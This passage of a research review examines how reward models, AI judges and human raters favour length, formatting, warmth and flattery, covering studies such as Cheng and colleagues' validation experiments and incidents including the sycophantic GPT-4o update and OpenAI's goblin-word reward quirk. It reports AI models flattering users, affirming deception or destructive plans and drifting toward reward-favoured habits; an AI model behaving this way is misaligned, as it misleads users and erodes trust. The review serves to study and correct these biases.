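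The workers usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. Failure to detect the error explains this pattern better than a liking for agreement, especially since none of the workers had stated the misconception themselves. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't measure how much agreement appeals to the person who holds the belief. The false answers were also unusually persuasive, so a typical sycophantic answer would presumably do worse.

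### Validation in personal conflicts

Personal advice often can't be checked against facts, and the person judging the answer is also the person it flatters. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared advice from 11 models with advice from people. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total to see how such advice affects people.

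An earlier preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describes two experiments. In one, 804 people read one of four conflicts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. In every case, the top-voted comment had said yes and GPT-4o had said no. Participants imagined that they had posted the conflict, then read either GPT-4o's original answer or a version that GPT-4o had rewritten in the same style to say that the poster was in the wrong.

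In the other experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had a hidden instruction to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table shows the effect of the validating version compared with the critical one, in points on a 1-to-7 scale.

| Participants' rating | Reddit conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
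| How right the behaviour was | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, doing something to improve the situation, or changing one's behaviour. Participants rated the validating response about 9% higher for quality in both experiments and trusted the model 6% to 9% more. If developers train on ratings like these, they reward validation even though it makes people less willing to repair the relationship.

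The size of the preference depends on what the researchers compared validation with. In the live chats, the alternative was a model instructed to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people would choose such an adviser, and a balanced one might have scored closer to the validating model, or above it. Each participant saw only one version, so the experiments compare average ratings from two groups and don't record anyone choosing flattery over criticism.

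The effect on willingness to repair has a similar limit, since some of it may come from the critical model making people more willing rather than the validating model making them less willing. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault. The forum's verdict is at least an outside opinion that the Reddit users were in the wrong, although it mostly reflects American norms. In both experiments, participants reported only their intentions, right after reading or chatting.

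Participants don't seem to have recognised the validation as bias. They described the validating and critical models as objective, fair or unbiased about equally often. They may have rated the validating model highly because they thought its judgement was good, rather than because they knowingly enjoyed the flattery. The Decoder reports that telling participants the response came from an AI made no difference.

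### Human-like tone

The first of the two experiments also tested the effect of tone by presenting each verdict in either a friendly or a machine-like way. Tone made no difference to participants' judgements of the conflict, but it did affect how they saw the model. Validation made them more willing to use the model again, and this increase was 0.57 points smaller when the tone was friendly. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from almost no difference to 1.14 points, but it doesn't support the idea that flattery works best in a friendly tone.

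Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, found more direct evidence that users tend to prefer text that sounds less human-like, contrary to a common assumption in chatbot design. They developed a measure of how human-like a text sounds and applied it to more than 400,000 examples from preference and usage datasets. Wu and colleagues describe the result as holding across many settings, so people may like a human-like tone in some others.

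Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky also used their measure to train a model to sound less human-like, without reducing its performance. People who compared the responses preferred the less human-like ones because they contained more information for their length and were more honest about what a language model can do. These reasons are partly about content, not just style. A sentence such as "I'm here for you" takes up space without answering the question, so removing it makes a response denser as well as less human-like. The result therefore doesn't show whether people would prefer the less human-like response if both contained the same information in the same number of words.

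## Style bias in AI judges and reward models, and what training does with it

Style bias is easier to test in reward models and AI judges than in people. Someone who has read one version of an answer reads the next version differently, and if each version goes to a different group, the groups themselves may differ. A reward model scores each answer independently, so a researcher can change one feature of an answer, score it again and attribute the whole difference in score to the change. An AI judge usually compares two answers in a single prompt, where their order may affect the result, but the researcher can run the comparison in both orders.

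Changing only one feature of an answer is still the hard part. Formatting is the easiest feature to isolate, because deleting the symbols for bold type doesn't change any words.

### Removing the formatting from an answer

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, collected answers from small chat models and removed one feature, such as bold type or emojis, from each. This gave them 200 otherwise identical pairs per feature. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each of six scorers preferred the version with the feature, counting a tie as half. A scorer with no preference would get 50%.

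| Scorer | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 |
| Zephyr | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 72.0 | 58.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo is a general model used as a judge, and Skywork-Critic is a specialised judge. The next three are reward models. Zephyr is a DPO-trained chatbot with no separate reward model, so Zhang and colleagues scored each answer by how much more probable it was under Zephyr than under Zephyr's base model.

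Every scorer except Zephyr favoured bold type, but they disagreed about other formatting. Answers with emojis won 97% of the time with Skywork-Critic and 15% with FsfairX. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that other researchers trained further on data meant to remove several known biases. That data didn't cover formatting, and OffsetBias favoured bold type less than FsfairX did and lists more.

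These percentages measure how often the formatted answer scored higher, not by how much. If a reward model gives bold type a tiny bonus, the bold answer will win 100% of the pairs that are otherwise identical, but the same bonus might almost never lift a worse answer above a better one. Zhang and colleagues found cases where GPT-4 chose a well-formatted answer over one with better content, but they present these only as examples.

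### Longer, vaguer and more agreeable answers

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, June 2025) tested five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones). In one example, the jargon version of an answer about exercise replaces "healthy blood pressure" with "hemodynamic homeostasis".

They used 100 questions for each feature. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to increase the feature, and then rewrote that version to reduce the feature again. The test compares only the two rewrites, because rewriting tends to change other things too, such as an awkward phrase, and a scorer comparing a rewrite with the original might respond to those changes rather than to the feature.

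The method only reduces the problem. GPT-4o's instruction for length was to make the answer longer and change nothing else, which is strictly impossible. In the printed example for vagueness, the vague answer is a series of labelled points and the specific one is ordinary prose, so some of the preference for vagueness may be a preference for structure.

Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the pairs to four reward models, all trained on a public collection of preference data called Skywork, and to three AI judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human verdict. Online workers in the United States and Britain judged the pairs for four of the features. The vagueness questions required knowledge of language-technology research, so three of the researchers judged those pairs themselves. This makes the human verdict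 on vagueness less independent than the others.

The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. For jargon the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%, so the reward models were roughly indifferent to jargon, while people disliked it. The reward models chose the version structured with lists 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. People chose the more sycophantic version about half the time and the reward models chose it somewhat less often, but the AI judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

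A reward model and the human majority disagreed on 39.4% of pairs on average. The rate was about 13% for structure and over 50% for jargon and vagueness, where choosing at random would have matched people about as well. However, the human verdicts are also unreliable for some features. Based on the agreement rates in the paper, the three readers were unanimous on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random. A reward model that went against the majority on one of these pairs may well have agreed with one of the readers.

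To find out where the biases might come from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one of the two answers was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. On average, the five features correlated moderately with a reward model's preferences on the rewritten pairs (0.36) and slightly negatively with people's preferences (−0.12).

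They suggest that reward models turn mild imbalances in the data into strong preferences. This is plausible, but all four reward models were trained on the same data, so they can't be compared with one trained on more balanced pairs. Annotators slightly favoured jargon in the training data, while readers clearly disliked it in the experiment. Both findings can hold, because jargon in ordinary answers often comes with expertise, and GPT-4o's rewriting added jargon without adding expertise.

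### Training a reward model out of a bias

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. For each feature, they took 500 to 1,000 training pairs in which neither answer showed it, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model further on the modified pairs.

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. The table shows the change for each feature in percentage points.

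| Feature | How often the reward models chose it | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The corrected reward models chose every feature less often, but their agreement with people improved by more than chance could easily explain only for vagueness and jargon. For structure and sycophancy, agreement may even have fallen. The reward models had already been choosing those two features no more often than people did, so penalising them pushed the models away from people's preferences. The method suits features that people dislike and a reward model doesn't penalise. The researchers didn't use the corrected reward models to train a chatbot,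 so the method's most important use is untested.

### Setting the length difference to zero

Correcting a judge's verdicts afterwards takes fewer resources than retraining the judge. AlpacaEval, an automatic leaderboard, used GPT-4 Turbo to compare each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo. A model's score was its win rate. These scores needed correcting because developers could raise them just by asking for longer answers. The baseline model beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time when told to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% of the time when told to be concise.

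In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues estimated what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They started with a formula much like the one behind Arena's style control, for the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer:

P(model wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(m + w × d + q))

Here m is the model's strength relative to the baseline, d measures the difference in length, w is the weight given to d, and q allows for instructions that are harder or easier for the baseline. To calculate d, the difference in length is divided by its standard deviation and put through the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The value of d is 0.76 for an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and 0.96 for an answer two standard deviations longer, so beyond a certain point extra words barely change it.

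After fitting the formula to the judge's verdicts, they set d to zero for every instruction, changed nothing else, and averaged the predicted win rates. For example, if m is −0.4, w is 1, q is 0 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the formula predicts that the model wins 59% of the time. With d set to zero, the prediction falls to 40%, so a model that seemed better than the baseline is worse at equal length.

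Unlike style control, the formula gives each model its own weight for length. A developer could exploit this by making a model shorten its answers whenever it was doing badly, because the regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and remove them. To counter this, Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on large weights, which makes the regression attribute losses to the model's strength first.

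With the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise, ordinary and detailed versions. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were much shorter than the baseline's, rose 20 places. The models that fell furthest were open-source ones trained with RLHF.

Correcting for length raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, the highest of any automatic benchmark that Dubois and colleagues knew of in 2024. The comparison covered 38 models, and the p-value for the improvement was 0.07, so it may have been partly luck. Arena's own style analysis later found that its voters also favoured longer answers, and this comparison used an Arena ranking with no adjustment for length. If the improvement is real, GPT-4 Turbo favoured longer answers more strongly than the voters did. Like style control, though, the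 correction may also remove credit for useful detail.

### Judges that disagree about length

Results such as these led to the common claim that AI judges prefer long answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this claim on five models between April and June 2025, using 50 pairs of answers. Each pair had a short answer and a longer version with added detail but no new facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the longer ones 178. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one, so it ranges from −1 (always shorter) to 1 (always longer). Soumik also compared markdown answers with plain prose answers that had the same content.

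| Judge | Longer answer | Longer answer, after step-by-step reasoning | Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.68 |

With a simple judging prompt, Llama and both Gemini models favoured the longer answer, GPT-4o was about neutral, and Claude slightly favoured the shorter one. Claude's score reflects a difference of six pairs out of 50, which may well be chance. The gap between Claude and Llama is 28 pairs, which is much less likely to be chance. In 16 of the pairs, however, the version meant to be expanded was shorter than the original. Soumik scored those pairs by actual length, so the original counted as the longer answer.

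The scores depended on the prompt as well as the model. When Soumik asked the judges to reason step by step, GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's became slightly positive. The same instruction reduced Claude's preference for markdown from +0.68 to +0.49, so a prompt that weakens one bias can strengthen another.

In another 25 pairs, one answer was full-length and the other was the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. Here the longer answer was more complete, and each of the five judges chose it at least 88% of the time. So a judge that dislikes padding may still reward completeness. Whether AI judges prefer longer answers depends on the judge, the prompt and what the extra words contain.

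Markdown had a larger effect than length for every judge except Llama. The effect of markdown also varied with the topic. Claude chose markdown for every maths question but had no overall preference for creative writing. Some of this may be good judgement, since headings and code blocks help more in technical answers than in stories. Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs and preferred markdown 57% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred it 97% of the time. Two readers are too few to establish human taste, and these two agreed on only 53% of the pairs, but the gap between them and Gemini is very wide.

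### How much of the gain from training is length

Like a biased judge, a biased reward model produces misleading scores, but it can also change how a chatbot writes. Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the improvement in reward comes from longer answers alone. They trained Llama 7B, a small model from 2023, with three preference datasets. WebGPT contains annotators' choices between answers to general questions, Stack contains readers' votes on technical answers, and RLCD contains pairs of answers that a model wrote when instructed to be helpful or unhelpful.

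The researchers sorted the answers from before and after training into 20-token groups by length and compared the average reward within each group. If training had improved answers of a given length, these averages would rise. If it had only made answers longer, more of them would fall into the longer groups, but the averages would stay the same. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within groups.

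| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the untrained version, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the untrained version, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

In the table, "untrained" means before preference training. The 2% for WebGPT is less precise than it looks, since few answers from before and after training were similar in length. In a run that kept the model closer to its starting point, the figure was 15%. The high share for Stack may be partly due to a length limit, because those answers were already near it and could not grow much.

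The last row comes from a more direct experiment, in which Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewards length alone, 1 − |length / target − 1|. With a target of 156 tokens, an answer of that length gets the full reward of 1 and an answer of 78 tokens gets 0.5. The resulting models did about as well as those trained with a learned reward, although the formula contained no information about what people prefer.

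OpenAI models stood in for human judges in these comparisons, and they may be biased towards long answers, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the model trained on length alone wrote 118 tokens on average and won 56% of the time. Picking the longest of eight answers from the same model before this training gave 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the training penalty for drifting too far from the original model steers the trained model towards adding description instead of repeating itself.

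They also changed the preference data, which is the kind of experiment that the causal question calls for. In the original WebGPT data, the longer answer had won only 55.7% of the time, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, and the results differed by dataset:

- **WebGPT.** The correlation with length disappeared, but the reward model then picked the preferred answer only 52.6% of the time, hardly better than guessing.
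- **Stack.** The correlation also disappeared. The chatbot's answers shrank to 148 tokens, shorter than before any preference training, and beat those from standard training 57% of the time.
- **RLCD.** The correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62.

In the Stack experiment, an imbalance in the preference data did make the chatbot wordier. The RLCD result shows that balancing the data isn't always enough. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models through training and found that they learned little from most pairs, and that their most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. Length is easy to learn, so it can dominate even when the data favours it only slightly.

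### A few hundred biased pairs

Zhang and colleagues studied the same question in the opposite way, by adding a bias to the data. They removed all pairs containing bold type or lists from a preference dataset, then mixed in a few pairs in which the two answers were identical except that the preferred one had the formatting. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on each mixture. The table shows how often each model preferred the formatted version of an otherwise identical answer.

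| Share of biased pairs added | Lists | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. Nothing else changed, so this is strong evidence that a small part of the data can create a bias. But 500 ordinary pairs might not have the same effect. The two answers in each added pair differed only in formatting, and the formatted one was always preferred. In ordinary preference data, the two answers differ in many ways at once, and the more heavily formatted one is preferred only some of the time.

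When Zhang and colleagues used these reward models to train Llama 3 8B with DPO, the bias carried over, and the chatbot's answers contained bold type and lists more often than before. This happened even with the reward model whose training data had been cleaned of all formatted pairs.

The training method also mattered. In the simplest version, the chatbot writes all its answers at the start, the reward model ranks them, and the chatbot is trained on that fixed set. In the iterative version, the chatbot writes new answers after each round, so a habit from one round carries into the next. One round of iterative training on 20,000 prompts produced about as strong a bias as training with a fixed set on 60,000, and further rounds strengthened the bias.

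Deleting every pair that contained formatting removed 57% of the data and made the reward model worse. A more successful remedy trained the reward model to predict the preferences from two scores, one for quality and one for formatting. Training discouraged correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting, and encouraged it for the formatting score, so a developer can set the formatting score aside. The preference for bold fell from 89.0% to 50.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, with little or no loss of accuracy on other comparisons. The method requires someone to name the feature in advance and be able to count it, which is easy for bold words but not for flattery.

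### Training a model to sound warm

Warmth is hard to count and hard to separate from what an answer says. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models from 2024 (GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 32B and Mistral Small) to sound warmer. They rewrote chatbots' replies from real conversations in a warmer style, then trained each model to imitate the new replies, without using a reward model. The rewriting instructions, printed in an earlier preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to keep all facts unchanged, add no formatting and avoid making the reply much longer.

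The warm models' error rates then rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. The study's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which must describe particular models or conditions rather than this average. A press release by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) calls the models "up to 30% less accurate", which blurs the difference between percentage points and percent. If a model's accuracy drops from 80% to 50%, its error rate rises by 30 percentage points, but it is 37.5% less accurate.

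The gap in error rate between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. When the user stated a wrong answer as their own belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

Any further training might damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, which was direct, concise and unemotional. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so further training alone is unlikely to have caused the warm models' mistakes. The warm models' answers were shorter than the originals', but allowing for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Scores on standard tests of general knowledge and maths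 were mostly unchanged, so the warm models had apparently not lost their knowledge. The exception was the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose general knowledge score fell by 8.6 points.

These controls isolate the effect of learning from warm replies. The models tested were released in 2024, and those that Singhal and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues trained are smaller and no newer, so all these effects may be larger or smaller in current chatbots. Learning by imitation may also work differently from learning through a reward, although Ibrahim and colleagues found signs that instructing a model to be warmer, without training it, can do similar harm.

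It is less clear that ordinary warmth is the cause. The rewriting instructions were to validate the user's feelings, reassure the user, and sound like a close friend. A model trained on thousands of replies that validate feelings may also learn to validate claims, even if every fact in those replies is correct. Testing this would require a third set of replies that were friendly and informal but contained no validation.

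## Problems of style in released models

Developers rarely publish the data that would show whether a biased reward shaped a commercial chatbot's style. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from releases that went wrong, after complaints pushed the developer or a leaderboard's operators to explain what happened.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, in April 2025. In its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Meta cited a score of 1417 on LMArena (Chatbot Arena's name at the time) for "an experimental chat version" of the model. This version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. Meta had tuned it for conversation, but people who downloaded Maverick got a different version. Some AI researchers accused Meta of trying to manipulate the leaderboard.

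LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version consistently wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. Length and formatting are associated with winning in Arena's regressions, and this version dropped in the ranking when Arena controlled for style and tone.

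LMArena also added the public version to the leaderboard. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduces a post of 11 April in which a user said it came 32nd. AiNews reports that this version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Meta said that it had optimised the experimental version for "conversationality" and that it often tries out different variants. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules didn't expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". However, readers were not told that the score didn't apply to the model they could download. LMArena said in a statement (reproduced in Willison, 2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. LMArena changed its policies as a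 result.

The two versions presumably share a pretrained base, so the gap of 30 places should come mostly from later training or from settings such as hidden instructions. Comparing them is therefore more informative than comparing two developers' models, which differ in many more ways. But tuning a model for conversation can improve the content of its answers as well as their style, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of style alone. Findeis and colleagues have since compared the two versions trait by trait.

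### Meta's 27 private variants

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested in one month before it released Llama 4. The count is based on battles that the researchers collected at random from the site between January and March 2025, according to Cohere, the AI developer where several of them work. Arena has published a list of claims in the study that it considers wrong, which does not include this count.

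Testing many variants and publishing only the best score can inflate a rating through luck. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants, and each gets 500 votes against evenly matched opponents. Chance would typically move each score by about 15 Elo points up or down, so the highest score would be about 30 points too high on average. With 3,000 votes each, the highest score would be about 13 points too high.

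Arena estimates a similar gain, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero as new users vote on the chosen model. It objects to a simulation in which private testing raised a score by more than 100 points, because Singh and colleagues chose the spread of the simulated scores themselves. The objection is fair, since luck alone is unlikely to produce so large a gain if the variants are equally good.

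The two sides also disagree about an experiment in which the same model, submitted twice, scored 1069 and 1054. Arena replies that the difference is only noise, because the margins of error, about 20 to 27 points, overlap. That is true, but a developer who can discard the lower score still benefits from the noise.

The other effect of private testing matters more for style. If the variants differ in manner, the developer can learn which manner Arena's voters prefer and release that one. Its higher score would reflect a real preference and would persist as new votes came in. Arena argues that any sizeable gain must come from substantial improvements to the model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. But votes don't show whether a model won because it was more accurate or because voters liked its layout and tone. How Meta's 27 variants differed is not public,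 so Meta may not have been searching for the most popular style.

Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and found that raising the share of Arena data from 0% to 70% increased its win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, with no human votes. The result shows that Arena data can help a model do well on Arena-like prompts, but not that the model would rank higher on the leaderboard.

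Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they began the study out of frustration at how rarely one of those models appeared in battles. Arena denies favouring large companies. It says any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025. Singh and colleagues launched private variants during that period to study the practice.

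Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every variant's score and limiting each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. Arena instead promised to state that developers may test several variants. It also said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. The new votes would reduce the effect of luck on the score, but the discarded scores would remain unpublished. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, had asked for a note beside each leading model that lists how many variants its developer had tried and their scores.

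### The sycophantic GPT-4o

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the chatbot began to praise almost any idea, and users reported that it even supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI later acknowledged that the updated model also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

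By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was not acceptable. It changed the system prompt (the hidden instructions that precede every conversation) that night, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company said it had wanted to make the default personality more intuitive, but had put too much weight on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Willison (2025) called this account "relatively thin" and much preferred the company's second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May.

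The second post describes how OpenAI trains with several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The result depends on the weight each signal gets. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

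An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on users' feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60, so the change in weights alone makes training push the model towards flattery.

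OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, and the company says only that each may have contributed. Going back to the old version shows that something in the update was responsible, but not which part. To find out, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without the thumbs signal and compare the results, and it has not published such a test.

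### Why the tests favoured release

OpenAI had several kinds of evidence before the launch, and most of it looked good.

| Check before release | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
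| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

The trial with users was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, choices between two answers and how much people use the model. The new reward signal also came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, training on their feedback makes the model more flattering, and the model then scores better in a trial that counts thumbs-up. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which participants rated validating responses higher, are consistent with users rewarding flattery.

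The expert testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether these vague misgivings justified holding back an update with good results. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and now calls this the wrong decision.

The testers were right, but this doesn't show how much developers should trust such impressions in general. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, but doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine. If testers nearly always had some complaint, "slightly off" was a weak warning. A specific test for sycophancy would have been more useful, and OpenAI said it would add one to its release process.

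OpenAI also promised to treat behaviour, including personality, as a possible reason to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good. It planned to let some users try certain models early and give direct feedback, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

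### Goblins in the GPT-5 series

The GPT-4o update affected how ChatGPT responded to people's beliefs and plans. The next problem was much less serious, but OpenAI traced its cause in more detail. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 29 April 2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors.

OpenAI first noticed the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company was checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was not especially alarmed at the time. It doesn't say how common either word was before the launch, so these percentages don't show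 how many users would have noticed.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time there was a clue to the cause. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which added instructions to the system prompt. The instructions for "Nerdy" were to be playful, to enjoy the strangeness of the world and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so its responses contained on average about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

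Some of this comes from the instructions, since a model told to be playful will use odd metaphors. But mentions kept rising from one version to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit.

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. One reward, meant to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it tended to give higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. A reward unrelated to the words should do so in about half.

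Comparing answers to the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks both call for more goblins and get higher scores. The answers could still have differed in other ways. Those with goblins may have been more playful throughout, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. OpenAI could have replaced "goblin" with a duller word and scored the answer again to see whether the word itself raised the score. This may not matter much for the model's habits, because if answers with goblins score higher for any reason, training makes the model more likely to write them.

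### How the habit spread beyond one personality

Only conversations with the Nerdy instructions received this reward, yet ChatGPT also wrote about goblins without them. OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned goblins during training, and the rate rose in nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. For example, if it tripled from 1% to 3% with the instructions, it might have tripled from 0.01% to 0.03% without them.

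This is possible because all the personalities use the same model. The instructions are only text at the start of the conversation, while training changes the model's parameters, which it uses in every conversation. An adjustment that makes "goblin" more likely after the Nerdy instructions can easily make it a little more likely elsewhere.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward makes the word more common in the answers that the model writes during training. Developers often reuse such answers as examples in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate them. The model then learns the word again, even when the reward is no longer there. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, models picked up the habits of whichever model had written their training text, which makes this step quite plausible.

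GPT-5.5 seems to be an example. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI's search of that data also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

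OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data for later models. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to avoid mentioning goblins to Codex, where employees had immediately noticed them. The instruction suppresses the habit without changing the model. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who like the goblins.

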